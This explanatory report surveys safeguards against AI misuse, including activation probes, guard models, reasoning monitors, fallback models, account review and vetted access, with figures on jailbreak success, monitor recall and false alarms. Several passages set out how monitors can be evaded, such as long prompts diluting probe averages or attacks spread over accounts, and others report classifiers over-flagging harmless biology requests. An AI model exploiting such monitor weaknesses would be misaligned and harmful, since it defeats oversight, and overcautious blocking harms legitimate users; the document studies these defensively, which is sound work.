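A real probe does the same sum with far more numbers, but it adds very little computation because the chat model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much it adds for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. A probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters has to process the text from scratch, which takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

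### Learning where the harm begins

The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training exchange has only one label. This is a problem when a harmful exchange starts harmlessly.

Suppose two exchanges share the same question and the same opening paragraph about how a pesticide works. One goes on to explain safe storage and is labeled 0, while the other goes on to explain how to hurt people and is labeled 1. The activations over the shared opening are identical, so an ordinary training loss pushes the probe toward both 0 and 1 on the same input. The loss is lowest at 0.5, so the probe learns to score a harmless paragraph as halfway between safe and dangerous.

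Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe itself finds most harmful:

loss = Σ weightₜ × BCE(y, scoreₜ)

weightₜ = e^(zₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z/τ)

BCE is the usual penalty for a score far from the label y, and the constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. The effect is easy to see with only four positions per exchange, where the probe gives each one a logit of −4 (a score of 2%) or +4 (98%):

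| Exchange | Ordinary average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: two opening positions at −4, two later ones at +4 | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless: all four at −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless: three at −4, one at +4 | 1.02 | 4.01 |

In the harmful exchange, the probe behaves as we want, but the ordinary loss penalises it heavily for calling the opening harmless. The weighted loss nearly removes that penalty by giving the opening only 0.03% of the weight. In the last row, a single confident false alarm makes the weighted loss almost as high as if the whole exchange were wrong. That suits a classifier that stops an answer at the first alarm.

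The logits in this loss are averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has +8, the average is still −3.25. In deployment, the system instead uses a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The weighting and the averaging each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. Together they also beat the training method of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, which gradually shifted the loss towards the highest score so far. Using more than about a quarter of the training data did not improve the probe.

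### Results on Anthropic's red-team exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons-related information. The training data included no exchanges from these people. They compared the probe with a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third of its size. They set each threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

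The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller text classifier and almost as many as the Haiku one. It worked best when it read all the layers, letting about 1.4% of attacks succeed. The true figure may be higher, because an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point, even after harmful text had appeared. The team also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover longer conversations.

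The probe's main weakness was that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, so some of its success against attacks may come from being stricter about science in general. It's hard to tell how much, because Cunningham and colleagues don't publish the size of the difference.

### Why averaging a probe with a text classifier helps

Averaging two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, the averaged error has (1 + ρ)/2 times that variance. Averaging therefore removes only 5% of the variance when ρ is 0.9, but 25% when ρ is 0.5.

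On the jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The paper doesn't establish the cause. One plausible reason is that both text classifiers are small models fine-tuned to judge the same words, so wording that causes an error in one tends to cause an error in the other. The probe instead reads the computations of a larger model, which has to understand a request well enough to answer it.

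Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a logit above 0. For a disguised harmful exchange, the probe gives +3 and the text classifier gives −1, so the average is +1. For a harmless chemistry question, the probe gives +2 and the text classifier gives −4, so the average is −1. The text classifier alone would miss the harmful exchange, and the probe alone would block the chemistry question, but the average classifies both correctly.

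In the tests, averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped clearly more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly and took more compute. The team chose the weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The production system gives the probe 55% of the weight and the Haiku classifier 45%.

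When the team ran the Haiku classifier only on exchanges with a high probe score, the combination still stopped more attacks than the classifier did by reading every exchange, and it used about a hundredth of the computation.

### Google's probes and the problem of long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their results show how much depends on the way a probe combines its token scores. The simplest probe averages over the whole prompt. The version they selected for further tests computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest one. Both learned only from short prompts. The table compares them with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier:

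| | Simple average | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wrongly flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| *Missed* | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
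| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Automated red teaming | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe misses attacks in long prompts because it averages over all the tokens, most of which are harmless. If 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt have a logit of +5 and the rest have −5, the average is −4.99. A probe that used the single highest token score instead caught every long attack but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Averaging over short runs of tokens, much like Anthropic's 16-token average, avoids both problems.

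Another solution is to train on long prompts. This gave a slightly lower overall error than the selected probe, but training cost 22 times as much, partly because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory. Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 probe designs. The best designs also took maximum scores across tokens and performed about as well as the selected probe.

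The selected probe wrongly flagged fewer than half as many harmless security questions as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, so probes don't inevitably over-flag specialist subjects. But it flagged more than twice as many ordinary prompts, which make up most traffic, and missed twice as many of the automated red-team attacks. Combining the two again helped. When the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than for either alone, although these estimates are very uncertain.

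Google has since used this work to deploy probes in Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues tested only prompts and leave monitoring outputs to future work. They also say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI introduced activation classifiers in July 2026 for two of the three GPT-5.6 models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), they detect activation patterns which suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content in high-risk areas. The system then stops showing new text to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. Depending on the result, the system blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm by the activation classifier therefore causes only a short pause. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers to detect the topic of a conversation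 in the first stage of its two-stage monitor.

OpenAI publishes no separate error rates for its activation classifiers. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the whole monitoring system had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, but OpenAI gives no false positive rate for that test. We can't tell how much the activation classifiers contribute without results for the same system with them removed. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model's safeguards as building on those of GPT-5.6, so OpenAI has kept the approach, at least in outline.

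### Does a model represent harm that its verdict misses?

Probes can show whether a model's internal state separates safe from unsafe text better than its direct verdict does. The most direct evidence comes from *LLM Safety From Within* by Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026). They built a classifier called SIREN on general-purpose models with no safety fine-tuning and compared it with guard models that other companies had fine-tuned from the same base models.

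SIREN first trains a linear probe on every layer and keeps the activations that the probe relies on most. It then feeds these into a small neural network, with more weight on the layers whose probes did best. The scores below are average F1 over seven public test sets of prompts and answers:

| Base model | Guard model fine-tuned from it | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 70.7 | 85.7 |
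| Qwen3 4B | 83.4 | 86.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 86.3 |

SIREN's score barely changes with model size, so even the 0.6-billion-parameter model seems to represent most of what these tests require. But SIREN was trained on the training portions of all seven sets, which helps a classifier learn what each set's makers counted as harmful. A fairer test used harmful reasoning written by other models, which SIREN had not seen in training. At the 8-billion-parameter size, SIREN beat the guard models on this test by 11.2 points on average, so familiarity with the labels doesn't explain its whole advantage.

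Guard models scored very poorly on records of AI agents' actions, but here too their internal states may contain the information needed to judge them. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studies series of actions that are unsafe although no single message is harmful. It finds that guard models' outputs don't reflect this risk, but that a classifier can detect it from their internal states. The direction that encodes this risk is almost at right angles to the one for harmful content, so a guard model that has learned to report harmful content would tend to miss it.

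Activations can also reveal what a model will do before it answers. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether seven reasoning models would give a harmful answer, using only the prompt and the preceding reasoning. Its probes were more accurate than three language models that read the same reasoning as text. Their accuracy again depended on combining many tokens. Taking the maximum over the whole sequence gave an average area under the ROC curve of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for the last token alone.

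In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (EACL 2026), Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues tested whether one layer's activations are enough to identify unsafe prompts. For each layer, they found the direction that best separated safe from unsafe prompts, then trained a linear classifier on the layer with the clearest separation. With only 500 training prompts per subject, a classifier on Llama 3.2 3B reached an F1 of 0.99 on finance and 0.96 on cybersecurity, while the best ready-made guard model scored 0.88 on both. The classifier scored only 0.74 on implicit hate speech, where the wording contains few signs of harm.

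These results are stronger evidence for the value of training on the right subject than for the value of activations. Each probe was trained on examples from the same test set and subject, while the guard models were not. Even a probe on BERT, a small encoder from 2018, beat the best guard model in most subjects.

Ermellino and colleagues also argue that the direction they found helps cause the model's decisions. They shifted the activations of unsafe prompts against that direction and gave them back to the same probe, which then classified nearly all of them as safe. But this result follows from the probe's formula. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, then replacing the activations a with a − αŵ lowers the logit by exactly α times the length of the original weight vector, so a large enough α will always change the verdict. They didn't test whether the shift changes the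 language model's own behavior, so the experiment shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

The evidence suggests that many errors arise in the step from internal state to verdict, and that fixing them doesn't always require a more capable base model. This evidence is weaker at the strict thresholds that matter most in deployment, because the studies of open models report F1 or area under the curve, and Anthropic compared its probe with separate classifiers rather than with Claude Sonnet 4's own verdict. To settle the question, someone would have to train a probe and a direct verdict on the same model with the same labels, then compare their recall at a 1% false positive rate.

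### Access, retraining and unfamiliar subjects

A probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company that rents a model through an online service normally doesn't have. The company could run an open model over the same text and probe that instead, but processing everything a second time would remove most of the cost advantage.

Each new model also needs a new probe. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because their activation patterns differ. Training a linear probe takes little compute, but the company still has to test it and set a threshold each time. *Prefix Probing* (2025) points out that methods based on internal features depend on the monitored model's own ability to recognise danger, so even a newly trained probe may find little useful signal in a weak model.

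New subjects can reduce probes' accuracy as much as long prompts do. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained probes on five models to separate 100 blatantly harmful requests from 100 everyday ones. On other requests of this broad kind, the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.996. Schwarz then tested the probes on 70 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. At the original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. They had learned to recognise dangerous topics, which was enough to separate the training examples.

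XSTest would not have revealed this problem, because the same probes flagged few of its harmless prompts. The activations did contain the necessary information, since new probes that Schwarz trained on the matched pairs could tell harmful from harmless requests in all three models tested. Simple classifiers based on word counts also got worse on the matched pairs, so the problem seems to come more from the training data than from the use of activations. Anthropic's long list of allowed chemistry addresses the same weakness, but an operator needs such examples for every subject the probe will judge.

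Even switching between two general safety datasets can break a probe. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on Aegis, the area under the curve was 0.72 to 0.88 for five of the models. For the two Gemma 4 models it was 0.31 and 0.46, worse than guessing. These two figures rose to 0.93 and 0.91 with the addition of a classifier, trained on Aegis, based on how the probe's score changed during the reasoning. An operator would need labelled examples from its own traffic both to notice such a failure and to repair it this way.

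## What can be done where a fast classifier is not reliable enough?

An unreliable classifier blocks harmless users and lets misuse through, and few remedies help with both. A second check after each flag, or a milder response to it, makes false alarms less damaging but doesn't address misuse the classifier missed. To limit missed misuse, the operator needs safeguards that don't depend on catching each exchange, such as training the main model to answer safely, reviewing whole accounts, or restricting who can use the model. OpenAI and Anthropic combine several of these. If they are still not enough, a company can withhold the model.

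### Escalation to a reasoning monitor

OpenAI uses a fast classifier for an easier task than judging whether an answer is dangerous. The system card for OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a July 2025 product that browses the web and uses other tools, describes a classifier that only detects whether content is about biology. If it is, a reasoning monitor assigns it to a category, which determines whether the user may see the answer. The main categories are weaponization, which has hardly any legitimate use; high-risk dual-use biology, meaning practical help with making or modifying something that replicates itself; and low-risk dual-use biology, such as general explanations. The system checks all of the product's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final output.

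OpenAI tested the two stages separately:

| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from everything else | Separate weaponization and high-risk dual use from other biology |
| Test material | Resembles production traffic | Deliberately hard cases |
| Labels | Synthetic | Assigned by biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

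If both recalls had been measured on the same set of dangerous items, their product, 0.960 × 0.838 = 80%, would be a good estimate of the share of dangerous biology the system catches. Even if the errors of the two stages were strongly correlated, the true share would have to lie between 79.8% and 83.8%.

The two figures describe different material. The topic classifier's 96.0% covers all biology, most of it harmless. Dangerous content could be easier to recognise as biology because it is more technical, or harder because someone has disguised it. The monitor's test set includes jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between the two dual-use categories. Its recall on ordinary dangerous requests is probably higher than 83.8%, while its recall on new jailbreaks could be much lower. So the 80% figure illustrates how misses add up over two stages, but it isn't a measurement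 of the system.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30,000 exchanges in a million concern biology and 100 of those are dangerous. At its published recall and precision, the topic classifier passes about 39,100 exchanges to the monitor, including 96 of the dangerous ones. If the monitor has 83.8% recall and a 1% false positive rate, it catches 80 of the dangerous exchanges and raises 390 false alarms. If the same monitor read all million exchanges, it would catch 84 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so using the topic classifier first removes 96% of the false alarms but misses four more dangerous exchanges.

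Having the monitor read only 4% of traffic also makes reasoning practical. At 250 tokens per verdict, it would write an average of about 10 tokens per exchange instead of 250. It could also have a 5% false positive rate and still wrongly stop only 0.2% of all exchanges. Being able to use a less strict threshold matters because reasoning tends to lower recall at strict ones.

It is uncertain whether the monitor could keep to 1% on biology. On OpenAI's hard cases, it raised about 46 false alarms for every 84 correct flags. The design also requires a subject that a classifier can recognise, such as biology, but fraud and harassment can turn up in a conversation about almost anything.

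Testing by outsiders gave mixed results. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers but not all. It judged the product more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested, but warned that heavy reliance on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI had given the institute the monitor's written reasoning and the policy text, which real attackers wouldn't have, and says it has patched all seven. A critical review, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, calls the safeguards moderately robust on the published figures, but says sophisticated users may well get past them more often than the test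 sets suggest.

OpenAI has kept this structure and extended it to cybersecurity. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes the GPT-5.6 version as a fast topical classifier for biology and cybersecurity followed by a trained "safety reasoner". OpenAI reports 94.8% recall for GPT-5.6's monitoring on difficult biology examples. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 83.8% because the examples are different, and without a false positive rate we can't tell how much of the gain comes from a stricter monitor.

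OpenAI also looks for misses before attackers find them. The *GPT-5.6* system card reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, equivalent to about 80 years of work for one NVIDIA A100 chip. The search continues while the model is in use, and OpenAI reproduces, fixes and retests the jailbreaks that people report. This should shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working, but the number of hours doesn't show how many jailbreaks remain.

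### Handing the request to a weaker model

One option is to change what happens after a flag, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user sees a notice. In its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competitor).

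A milder response justifies a lower threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, L the loss to a harmless user if the system intervenes, and B the harm that the intervention prevents if the request is harmful. Intervening is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means when

p > L / (L + B)

Suppose that a block does 1 unit of harm to a harmless user and prevents 99 units of harm when the user is harmful. The operator should then block when the probability of harm exceeds 1%. If giving a weaker answer instead does only 0.1 units of harm to a harmless user and still prevents 80% of the harm from a harmful one, the threshold falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 79.2), or about 0.13%. The operator can then act on much less suspicion and miss fewer harmful cases. This requires scores that are well calibrated at very low probabilities, which few of the public guard models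 seem to have.

The hand-over also requires that the weaker model be less dangerous. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyberattack skills, while the unrestricted version of Fable 5 scores far higher. This is some evidence that the hand-over works as intended for cybersecurity. But the fallback model also changes, and by August flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. A more capable fallback is more useful to harmless users whose requests are flagged, but also to attackers. Each time the fallback improves, Anthropic therefore has to check again how much harm the hand-over prevents.

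The harm a missed request can do depends on how much more capable the main model is than the fallback. Soon after the launch, Fable 5's classifier failed to divert requests from researchers at Amazon, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and demonstrated how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic, the fallback, Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the miss gave users nothing they couldn't have got from the fallback. On June 12 the US government nevertheless put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

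Before the launch, participants in an outside bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak of the cybersecurity safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

### How often Fable 5 fell back, and on whom

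At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate is per session, so it is hard to compare with the 0.05% of exchanges that the company's weapons classifiers flagged. If the figure were exactly 5% and each session had 20 exchanges, between 0.25% and 5% of exchanges would trigger a fallback, depending on how many were flagged in each affected session. Even the low end is five times the rate of the weapons classifiers, but the Fable 5 classifiers cover far more subjects, and Anthropic set them to be cautious.

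The fallbacks were also spread unevenly across users, which the average doesn't show. Most requests about biology or chemistry fell back, so a programmer might never see the notice while a biologist saw it constantly. Anthropic acknowledged from the start that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests and frustrate people. The filter was broad enough to catch ordinary questions, and when Anthropic narrowed it in August, it expected far fewer fallbacks for people who wanted to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or learn biology for a course. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and the company said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

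To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. This took about two months from the launch. Anthropic had considered holding Fable 5 back until the filter was better, and estimated that this would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

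### Hidden safeguards and why Anthropic dropped them

Users can at least notice a fallback. For people using Claude to develop competing models, Anthropic originally planned an intervention they could not see. In an explanation quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), the company said Fable 5 would still answer them, but less effectively, because it would alter the prompt, shift the model's activations or apply a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

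Hiding a safeguard makes it harder for attackers to find a way round it, because they can't tell when it triggers, but it also makes false alarms much worse. A researcher whose request triggers a visible fallback can reword it, complain or use another tool. If the fallback is hidden, the researcher gets a poor answer and may blame the method or publish a wrong result. The company also loses the complaints from which it would have learned of the error. A hidden safeguard therefore needs a much lower false positive rate than a visible one, and users can't check whether it has achieved that.

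AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the reversal on June 10, one day after the launch.

### Advising the main model

Instead of blocking a request, a classifier can also warn the main model of a possible risk and leave the decision to it. With GuardAdvisor, a guard model from April 2026, the main model receives the user's request together with a warning about the risk, and uses both to write its answer.

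The main model can correct some of the classifier's mistakes because it is usually much more capable. If a fast classifier flags a question about how to kill a process on a computer, the main model can recognise the mistake and answer normally. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and the main model corrects 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of harmless requests get an unnecessary refusal.

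The same freedom makes advice weaker than a block. Let m be the share of harmful requests that the main model would answer harmfully without help, R the classifier's recall on those requests, and a the share of warnings that change a harmful answer into a safe one. Then:

harmful answers remaining = m × (1 − R × a)

With m = 12% and R = 80%, a block (a = 1) leaves 2.4% of harmful requests with a harmful answer, while advice that works half of the time (a = 0.5) leaves 7.2%. Advice is likely to work least often against jailbreaks, because a prompt that has overridden the model's training may also override a warning. Much of the classifier's value comes from its independence from the main model, and advice reduces that independence.

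Passing a classifier's warning to the main model as advice adds little delay or computation when the warning comes from a check on the prompt, because the model hasn't started writing. If an output classifier flags the answer, the model has to write a second one, and the user either waits for it or sees the first one disappear. At a 1% flag rate, these second answers add only about 1% to the total text generated, so the delay matters more than the computation.

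A classifier that only advises the main model therefore seems best suited to subjects where wrongful refusals are the main problem and a single bad answer does limited harm. For requests for help with weapons, an operator would want a block that the main model can't overrule.

### Reviewing accounts over time

Some misuse becomes visible only over many exchanges. OpenAI analyzed how someone might make a biological weapon and concluded that they would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. This gives the company time to notice a pattern even if its classifier misses most of the individual questions.

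Combining weak evidence can improve reliability greatly. Suppose a classifier has 40% recall at a 1% false positive rate, and every account has 100 exchanges a month. A harmless account gets one flag on average, and an account with 20 harmful exchanges gets about nine. If errors are independent, an operator who reviews every account with six or more flags catches 92% of these harmful accounts and reviews only about 0.05% of the harmless ones.

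If 100 of a million accounts are harmful, that means about 630 reviews, of which roughly one in seven finds real misuse. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 210 hours. Checking each of the roughly one million flagged exchanges separately would take about 50,000 hours, at three minutes each.

The classifier's errors are not independent, though, and adding up flags makes this a bigger problem. A security professional who works all month on a subject where the classifier has a 10% false positive rate would collect about ten flags, and 94% of such people would reach the threshold of six. The count alone isn't enough to distinguish them from attackers, so human reviewers matter. They can look at the whole history and see, for example, that someone has spent the month fixing their own company's software.

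OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, to find and ban people who try to use ChatGPT agent to make a weapon. In extreme cases it may inform the police. It tested the process on two days of traffic from its own red-teamers. The process sent all the active red-teamers to the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned their accounts. This is encouraging, but a patient attacker would be harder to find than red-teamers, who attack constantly and have no reason to hide among harmless requests. OpenAI has since extended the idea to other risks, and the *GPT-5.5* system card includes a section on "actor level enforcement" among its cybersecurity safeguards.

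An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts or ask only questions that look harmless individually. OpenAI recognises that people might piece together dangerous knowledge over several sessions. It considers the risk low because people without a biology background gained little from ChatGPT agent in a test. Participants answered questions about producing two biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. Average scores rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one biological agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other.

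The test can't support much confidence on this point. Each quiz lasted an hour, while the threat that OpenAI describes takes weeks. The study also had only enough participants to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

Account review requires the company to keep people's conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began retaining all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who reach the models through other companies' services. It says this will help it find attacks spread across many requests and identify false positives. It also says that it logs every time an employee looks at the data, deletes nearly all of it after 30 days, and won't train new models on it. An attacker who spreads an attack over more than 30 days could still leave too little evidence in any 30-day period to be detected.

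The main weakness is that by the time a reviewer bans someone, that person has already read the answers. If a harmful project needs dozens of good answers over several weeks, a ban after the first ten can still prevent the harm. If a single answer can cause the harm, as with a method of self-harm, a ban comes too late and is probably the wrong response anyway.

### Training the main model to answer safely

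The less often the main model produces harmful answers, the less the classifier has to catch. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and to give only general answers on dual-use biology. It then measured how often the model's answers were safe without any monitoring:

| Test prompts | o4-mini, an earlier model | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written by red-teamers with relevant doctorates | 77.9% | 87.9% |
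| Borderline and high-risk prompts resembling real traffic | 90.5% | 96.9% |

OpenAI points out that the other safeguards have to handle the remaining 12% and 3% of cases. If the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the unsafe answers in the first row, about 2% of the prompts would still get a harmful answer. Like the product of the two recalls, this figure combines results from different test sets. It is also accurate only if prompts that defeat the training are no more likely than others to defeat the monitor.

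Safety training adds no computation when the model answers a question, and the model can use everything it understands about the conversation. But it also causes false alarms. Red-teamers who tested ChatGPT agent submitted 25 cases in which it seemed too cautious about harmless biology.

Newer training methods try to avoid the choice between a full answer and a refusal. The system card for OpenAI's *GPT-5* introduces "safe-completions", which train the model to be as helpful as it can within the limits of the safety policy. This training focuses on whether the answer would be dangerous rather than on guessing whether the user is. For a dual-use question, the model might explain the general principle but leave out the steps, so a genuine researcher would get a partial answer instead of a refusal.

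Tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that training a model to refuse still isn't enough on its own. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model occasionally gave hazardous information without the safeguards OpenAI adds around it, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. On BioTIER, a SecureBio test that mixes harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts, the best systems correctly refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining trained refusals with outside safeguards.

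### Vetted access

When a pharmacist and a poisoner send the same words, improving the classifier will not help tell them apart. The operator has to learn something about the person, most directly by checking who they are before giving access.

Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but without the cybersecurity safeguards. At launch, only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use it. A separate programme for selected biology researchers lifts the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cybersecurity ones. Anthropic's later Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to several models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's programme for ChatGPT agent keeps more of the protection. It lets approved customers in fields such as biodefence get detailed answers on dual-use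 subjects but still blocks weaponization.

Vetting also lowers the false-alarm rate among users who haven't been approved. Suppose that specialists are 1% of users but receive 80% of the false alarms. If the company approves half of them for a version with fewer restrictions, total false alarms fall by 40% with no change to the classifier. The company could then set a stricter threshold for everyone else.

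Checking people is slow, and it favours those who work for established institutions. A student, an independent security researcher or a scientist at a small foreign laboratory may have a good reason to ask but no easy way to prove it. Approved access can also be misused, because a trusted employee may have bad intentions or an outsider may steal a trusted account. OpenAI accepts that the safety of its system will depend partly on the security of the organisations it approves, but considers this risk minimal because of its strict conditions.

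Such checks are hard to add quickly. In June 2026, export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it had to block its American users too.

### Holding back the model

If none of this reduces the risk enough, a company can withhold the model. Anthropic partly did this in April 2026, when it gave the first Mythos-class model only to selected defenders. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had a more capable model that it did not plan to release at all. The article also reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities.

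Anthropic made a broader decision in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. In June, by contrast, it had released Fable 5 with a filter it knew was much too broad, because waiting for a better one would have delayed the model's benefits.

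Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, including which safeguards they build and how they test them. A release pause tied to filter quality follows from that view. How much the pause achieves depends on what counts as good enough. A published standard with a miss rate and a false positive rate would let outsiders judge whether Anthropic had met it. Amodei also wants the law to require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could in principle check error rates that companies now keep private.

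The same essay describes another delay, separate from the release pause. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, adds that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. The delay may also give the safeguards team more time, though better filters were not the main reason for it.

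Of these measures, only withholding a model stops the public from misusing it whatever the classifier's error rate. But it also denies the model to people with harmless uses for it, and the company loses live traffic it could have used to measure false alarms. According to Axios, Anthropic's staff used the unreleased model heavily for coding, agent tasks and generating data, so the company still had to guard against theft and against mistakes by the model. A pause by one company doesn't bind its competitors, and Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

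### What each alternative fixes and leaves open

| Alternative | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation to a reasoning monitor | Most false alarms from the fast classifier | Extra computation and delay on a small share of traffic | Anything the first stage misses; subjects with no recognisable topic |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Much of the harm from a false alarm, which permits a lower threshold | Worse answers for some harmless users, mostly specialists | Harm that the weaker model can also do |
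| Advice to the main model | False alarms that the main model can recognise | A second answer if the flag comes after the first | Jailbreaks that also make the model ignore the advice |
| Review of accounts | Misuse spread over many exchanges | Reviewers' time and users' privacy | Harm from a single answer; attackers with several accounts |
| Safety training | Many harmful answers, before any classifier sees them | Some unnecessary refusals | Jailbreaks and dual-use requests |
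| Vetted access | Dual-use requests from people the company can verify | Slow checks that exclude some legitimate users | Stolen accounts, insiders and everyone not yet vetted |
| Withholding release | Public misuse of that model | All of its public benefits | Theft, internal use and competitors' models |
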